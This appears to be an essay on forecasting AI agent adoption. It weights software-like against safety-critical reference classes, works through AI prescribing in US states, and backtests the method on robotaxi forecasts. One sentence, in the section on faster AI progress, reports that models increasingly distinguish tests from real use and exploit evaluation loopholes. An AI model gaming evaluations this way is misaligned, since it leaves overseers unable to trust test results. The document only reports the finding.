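| Typical bad error | A program that fails | Money sent to the wrong person | A drug that puts someone in hospital | A blackout |
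| Can someone undo it? | Yes, by restoring the old version | Often, at some cost | Not after the patient takes the drug | Only after hours or days |
| Who catches it first? | Automatic tests | Nobody, unless the firm audits | Sometimes the pharmacist | Protective switches, for some faults |
| Who bears the harm? | Mostly the firm that chose the agent | The retailer, or a customer it wrongly refuses | The patient | Everyone connected |
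| Whose permission? | The firm's | The firm's | The state's, perhaps the FDA's, and an insurer's | The grid operator's and its regulator's |
| New equipment? | No | No | No | Often |
| Trials a day | Thousands | About 1,000 at a large retailer | About eight in Utah's renewal pilot | Many in simulation, few in real emergencies |
| Weight on software | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Code gets the highest weight mainly because it takes little effort to check. Anthropic makes the same point in its study of agents' autonomy, and adds that checking may take significant effort in law, medicine or finance, which may slow the growth of trust there. Anthropic leaves open whether other industries will follow software's adoption curve. The weight of 0.9 applies to writing code that someone tests before release, not to an agent that changes a live system, where one command can delete customers' data.

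Refunds score lower than code because errors can stay hidden. A customer who is refunded too much rarely complains. A retailer that audits a sample of refunds every day could justify a weight closer to that of code.

The weight for prescriptions depends on the drug. The answers for an acne cream resemble those for refunds except on permission, while those for a heart drug are worse on nearly every question. The weight for the grid likewise depends on the task. The 0.05 applies to opening and closing switches, but agents could draft maintenance schedules for an engineer to check about as soon as they could draft any other document.

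A forecaster should not weight each comparison by counting answers, because a single answer can be decisive, as how easy it was to get permission was for Epic's sepsis alarm and for agents that operate live software.

### A worked forecast: AI prescribing in ten states

Suppose she wants the probability that by the end of 2030 AI will issue first-time prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval in at least ten US states. Before choosing any numbers, she should decide which doubtful cases count. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* leaves open whether a pharmacy in another state may fill a renewal that an AI issued under Utah's rules, so she counts a state only if its own law or waiver allows the AI to prescribe. She excludes AI that only adjusts a treatment a clinician started. For example, Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that in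 June 2026 UpDoc announced FDA clearance of an AI that talks to patients between appointments and changes their doses within limits a clinician has set. She counts a pilot if any adult with the condition can join.

By these rules, the count in December 2026 was zero or one, depending on whether Utah's acne pilot, the only candidate, had passed its first 100 patients. A physician approves those patients' prescriptions in advance, so the pilot, run by Nolla Health, qualifies only after that stage. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI treats only adults and does not cover severe acne.

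If prescribing spreads like consumer software, a company could extend an app from Utah to all the other states within weeks, and any company's app would count. She puts the probability of reaching ten states by 2030 at 0.9, leaving 0.1 for the chance that these products disappoint patients and their makers drop them.

**If it spreads like safety-critical technology.** The six transport technologies are a poor guide to acne cream, because the obstacle here is getting permission from one state after another. She needs cases in which states gave permission one at a time, such as sandbox laws, which let officials waive rules for a company for a limited period. Manatt Health names ten states with sandboxes for innovation in general or for financial products. Arizona passed the first in 2018 and Kansas the tenth seven years later, in July 2025. Utah passed the first AI sandbox in 2024, and at the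 same pace the tenth would arrive in 2031.

A sandbox law is also only the first step. Utah took about two years to go from its law to its first prescribing pilot, and a state on the same timetable would have to pass its law by 2028. Texas opened an AI sandbox in January 2026, but Manatt Health knew of no public activity in it by the summer. Of the seven states that introduced sandbox bills in the first half of 2026, only Connecticut passed one, and its law just requires officials to submit a plan by January 2028.

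States have other routes. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Wyoming is also waiving rules for AI, and that legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services. Manatt Health expected neither bill to advance in 2026 because both legislatures had adjourned.

She can check her probability by counting the candidate states. There are 15 if she adds Texas, Connecticut, Delaware, Idaho and Iowa, which have passed, drafted or proposed relevant laws, to the ten states with broader sandboxes. If Utah qualifies, nine of the other 14 must also qualify. If their decisions were independent, the probability of nine or more would be 21% if each had a 50% chance and below 1% if each had a 30% chance. But states copy one another, so many are more likely to adopt similar laws together than this calculation implies. For example, the Idaho and Iowa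 bills follow the same model text from the Cicero Institute, a think tank. A probability of 0.15 is therefore possible but on the high side.

**Combining the two.** Write *w* for the weight on consumer software, *a* for the probability that the software comparison gives and *b* for the probability from safety-critical technology. Then:

forecast = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*

With a weight of 0.2, this is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30.

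If *w* is the probability that AI prescribing will spread like software, the formula is the ordinary rule for averaging over possibilities. The software comparison contributes 0.18 of the 0.30, even though she thinks it is probably the wrong comparison, so she has to carefully justify choosing a weight of 0.2 over 0.1. The table shows how much the forecast changes with the weight or the probability from safety-critical technology, with the software probability fixed at 0.9.

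| Weight on software | *b* = 0.05 | *b* = 0.15 | *b* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 23% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 30% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 31% | 38% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 53% | 60% |

In the middle column, each extra 0.1 of weight adds 7.5 percentage points to the forecast. The software probability matters much less. Cutting it from 0.9 to 0.7 at a weight of 0.2 lowers the forecast by only four points, so she should spend her time on the weight and the record of state laws. That record supports a *b* of 0.05 to 0.15, and the need for permission in every state supports a weight of 0.1 to 0.2. These ranges give a forecast of 14% to 30%, with the illustrative figure at the top.

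She could get a closer reference class than the sandbox laws from the dates when individual states extended prescribing powers to nurse practitioners and pharmacists, because the same medical boards and doctors' associations took part in those debates.

### Evidence on mixing

There is little evidence on how to set these weights. Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical basis for deciding how much AI researchers' forecasts should count relative to those of superforecasters. A weight between two reference classes is at least as hard to test, because each event happens only once and nobody observes afterwards which class it "really" belonged to.

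How the forecaster combines the classes' probabilities matters less than how she weights them, unless the probabilities are extreme. Some forecasters average the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities. For the ten states, that gives 28% instead of 30%. If the classes' probabilities were 99% and 1%, with the same weight of 0.2 on the 99%, the ordinary average would be 21% and the log-odds average would be 6%. The ordinary average suits her case because she is unsure which class applies.

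The record of long-term AI forecasts is also poor. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI timelines that could not distinguish expert predictions from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. They have more confidence in forecasting platforms on short-term, well-specified questions, but warn that skill at those may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. A question about ten states in four years covers a long period for such a platform, but it has a date and a countable outcome, so it should be easier to forecast than the arrival of human-level AI.

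### What should move the weight

Sarma and colleagues recommend that decision-makers choose in advance the observable events that would make them reassess. For the prescribing forecast, a good trigger is whether a second state lets AI issue first-time prescriptions without prior approval by the end of 2027. Suppose she thinks this has a 95% chance if prescribing spreads like software and a 40% chance if it doesn't. If it happens, her weight should rise from 0.2 to:

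0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.37

The forecast then rises to 43%, or higher if the second state also raises *b*, as it should. If no second state has appeared, the weight falls to 0.02 and the forecast to about 17%. Both conditional chances are guesses, but writing them down now keeps her from deciding later that she had expected whatever happened.

Federal law could change the weight more than any single state could. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state sandbox can waive the state's own rules but not federal ones, which leaves open whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that the FDA has not commented publicly on Doctronic's renewals in Utah. She should raise the weight if the FDA announces that it will leave AI prescribing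 to the states, and cut it to almost nothing if the FDA orders either company to stop.

*Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (ABC News, 2025) describes a federal bill, introduced in January 2025, that would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorises it and the FDA approves it. If it passes, she should raise the weight only a little, because the bill would settle the legal question but also confirm that companies must get both permissions. Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI* describes another federal bill, from Senator Ted Cruz, that would let developers request waivers from federal rules, including the FDA's approval requirements. She should raise the weight more if this bill passes, because it would remove an obstacle.

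Other evidence supports a lower weight. Manatt Health reports that Colorado and Maine passed laws in 2026 that forbid licensed professionals to let AI make independent decisions in psychotherapy. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, see a wider trend of states limiting autonomous clinical decisions, though a few are opening sandboxes. Pennsylvania is suing the chatbot company Character Technologies for practising medicine without a licence, after one of its chatbots allegedly posed as a psychiatrist. If Pennsylvania wins, other states would have a way to act against AI prescribers without passing a new law. Utah's own medical board also objects, and its chairman told ABC News that he learned of the renewal pilot from the news.

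Some impressive figures should not change the weight. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. This is evidence of capability, which the forecaster already assumed when she set the software probability at 0.9. The figure also doesn't measure how harmful the remaining recommendations were.

### Allowing for faster AI progress

Faster AI shortens the wait for capability more than the wait for permission. If development takes up a share *f* of the wait and AI makes development *s* times as fast, then:

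new wait = old wait × (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

When development takes up 30% of the wait, doubling its speed shortens the wait by 15%, and a tenfold speed-up shortens it by 27%. Faster development can't shorten the wait by more than 30% unless it also shortens trials, approval or liability disputes.

Faster AI can help developers sort trial results, but it doesn't make patients enrol sooner or side effects appear earlier. It can also create new work. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes testing before release less reliable.

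AI does not change when legislatures meet. Texas held no session in 2026. Delaware's legislature adjourned in June while a state commission was still drafting a sandbox bill, so the bill has to wait for the next session. Four annual rounds of sessions remain before the end of 2030, and if other states take as long as Utah did to go from law to pilot, only laws passed in the first two rounds will lead to pilots by then. Liability legislation is moving no faster. States had introduced about 20 bills on AI liability by the summer of 2026 and passed none.

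Trust seems to grow with experience as well as with capability, even where no law restricts use. Anthropic found that the longest stretches Claude Code works before stopping rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Users were also trying harder tasks, so trust explains only part of the rise.

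She can account for faster progress by converting the time saved into a later deadline. Suppose a state normally takes four years to go from first debate to unsupervised prescribing, and faster development saves 15% of that, or about seven months. She then estimates what the safety-critical comparison would give for July 2031 at the old pace. Nine states had broader sandboxes six years after the first and ten had them after seven, so a few months can matter when the threshold is ten. It would be reasonable to raise *b* from 0.10 to 0.15, which adds four points at a weight of 0.2. Also raising the weight for the same reason would count faster progress twice.

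Nobody knows how large the speed-up will be. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, so the forecaster should average over several values of the speed-up, *s*. The adjustment matters far more for code, where development takes up nearly all of the wait and the firm can approve the agent on its own.

### Testing the procedure on robotaxis

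We can test the procedure on Paul Christiano's lost bet. A hypothetical forecaster at the end of 2017 wants to estimate the probability of robotaxis in ten US cities by July 2023. She knows that Google's project is eight years old, that nobody yet runs a driverless service for the public, and that five carmakers have promised self-driving cars for 2021.

Her answers to the seven questions nearly all favor the comparison with safety-critical technology. An error can kill, nobody can undo the harm, and strangers bear it. States must permit the service, the company needs cars and depots, and a fleet can drive only a limited number of miles a day. She therefore gives the software comparison a weight of 0.1. If robotaxis spread like smartphones after approval in 2021, as RethinkX expected, the probability of their reaching ten cities by 2023 would be about 0.9.

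For safety-critical technology, she uses TCAS, automatic landing and airbags, which took between 9 and about 21 years to reach their first approved use. Counting from 2009, that range gives a first approved use between 2018 and 2030. Only the shortest time would leave enough room to reach ten cities by mid-2023, so she puts the probability at 0.1. Her forecast is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

The event did not happen, and her Brier score is 0.03, far better than Christiano's 0.36. But she would have scored even better by ignoring the software comparison. Lower forecasts always score better when a question resolves "no", so it is fairer to ask the same forecaster about a date by which the event had happened, such as the end of 2026. Suppose the software comparison gives the event a probability of 1 by that date, and the safety-critical comparison gives it 0.2.

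| Forecast made in 2017 | By July 2023 (no) | By end of 2026 (yes) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 90% | 100% | 0.41 |
| Safety-critical only | 10% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Mixed, weight 0.1 on software | 18% | 28% | 0.28 |
| Mixed, weight 0.5 on software | 50% | 60% | 0.21 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The mixture scores better than either comparison alone, but with the weight that the seven questions suggested, it scores slightly worse than a 50% forecast for both dates. Christiano, whose 60% for 2023 implies at least 60% for 2026, averages 0.26 or better. The forecaster who gave almost all the weight to the airbag comparison was right about 2023 and badly wrong about 2026. The table covers only two dates for one event, so it is an illustration, not a measurement of accuracy.

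Hindsight could have influenced this test in several ways. The seven questions come partly from studying what delayed robotaxis, so we should expect them to place robotaxis on the slow side. The bet is well known because Christiano lost it, and a test that used only famous failures would favor cautious forecasts. The choice of starting date also matters. If the count had started in 1986, when Carnegie Mellon's truck drove itself, the same waits would have ended between 1995 and 2007, and a forecaster in 2017 might have concluded that robotaxis were overdue. Finally, probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 are easy to pick when one knows the answer. A proper test would need dozens of old questions, chosen by someone who did not know the outcomes, and forecasters who used only documents from the time.

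### Judging someone else's forecast

Someone who reads a forecast about AI agents can check it with a few questions.

1. Is the event ability, permission or use, and who will decide whether it has happened?
2. Do the past cases end in that same event, and do they all start from the same one?
3. Do they include products that failed?
4. Does the forecast concern one action or a whole occupation?
5. How many error-free cases would the task need, and how long would it take to collect them?
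6. Which parts of the wait does the forecaster expect faster AI to shorten?
7. How far does the answer move if the weight on software changes by 0.1?
8. Has the forecaster given a probability, and does she profit if people believe it?

Each of the two common mistakes leaves recognisable signs.

| Software's speed applied to safety-critical work | Driverless cars' delays applied to work that is easy to check and undo |
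|---|---|
| The evidence is sign-ups, downloads or a demonstration | The evidence is the decades that airbags or robotaxis took, including the wait for people to replace their cars |
| Doctors who ask a chatbot for advice count as adopters of unsupervised AI | Agents that already do the work, with someone checking it, do not count at all |
| Nobody in the forecast has the power to refuse | The forecast assumes a regulator where the firm can decide alone |
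| A low average error rate settles the question of safety | The agent must reach many nines, although a test or a refund would correct most errors |
| The date moves forward whenever a new model comes out | The date stays put after people have started using the agent |
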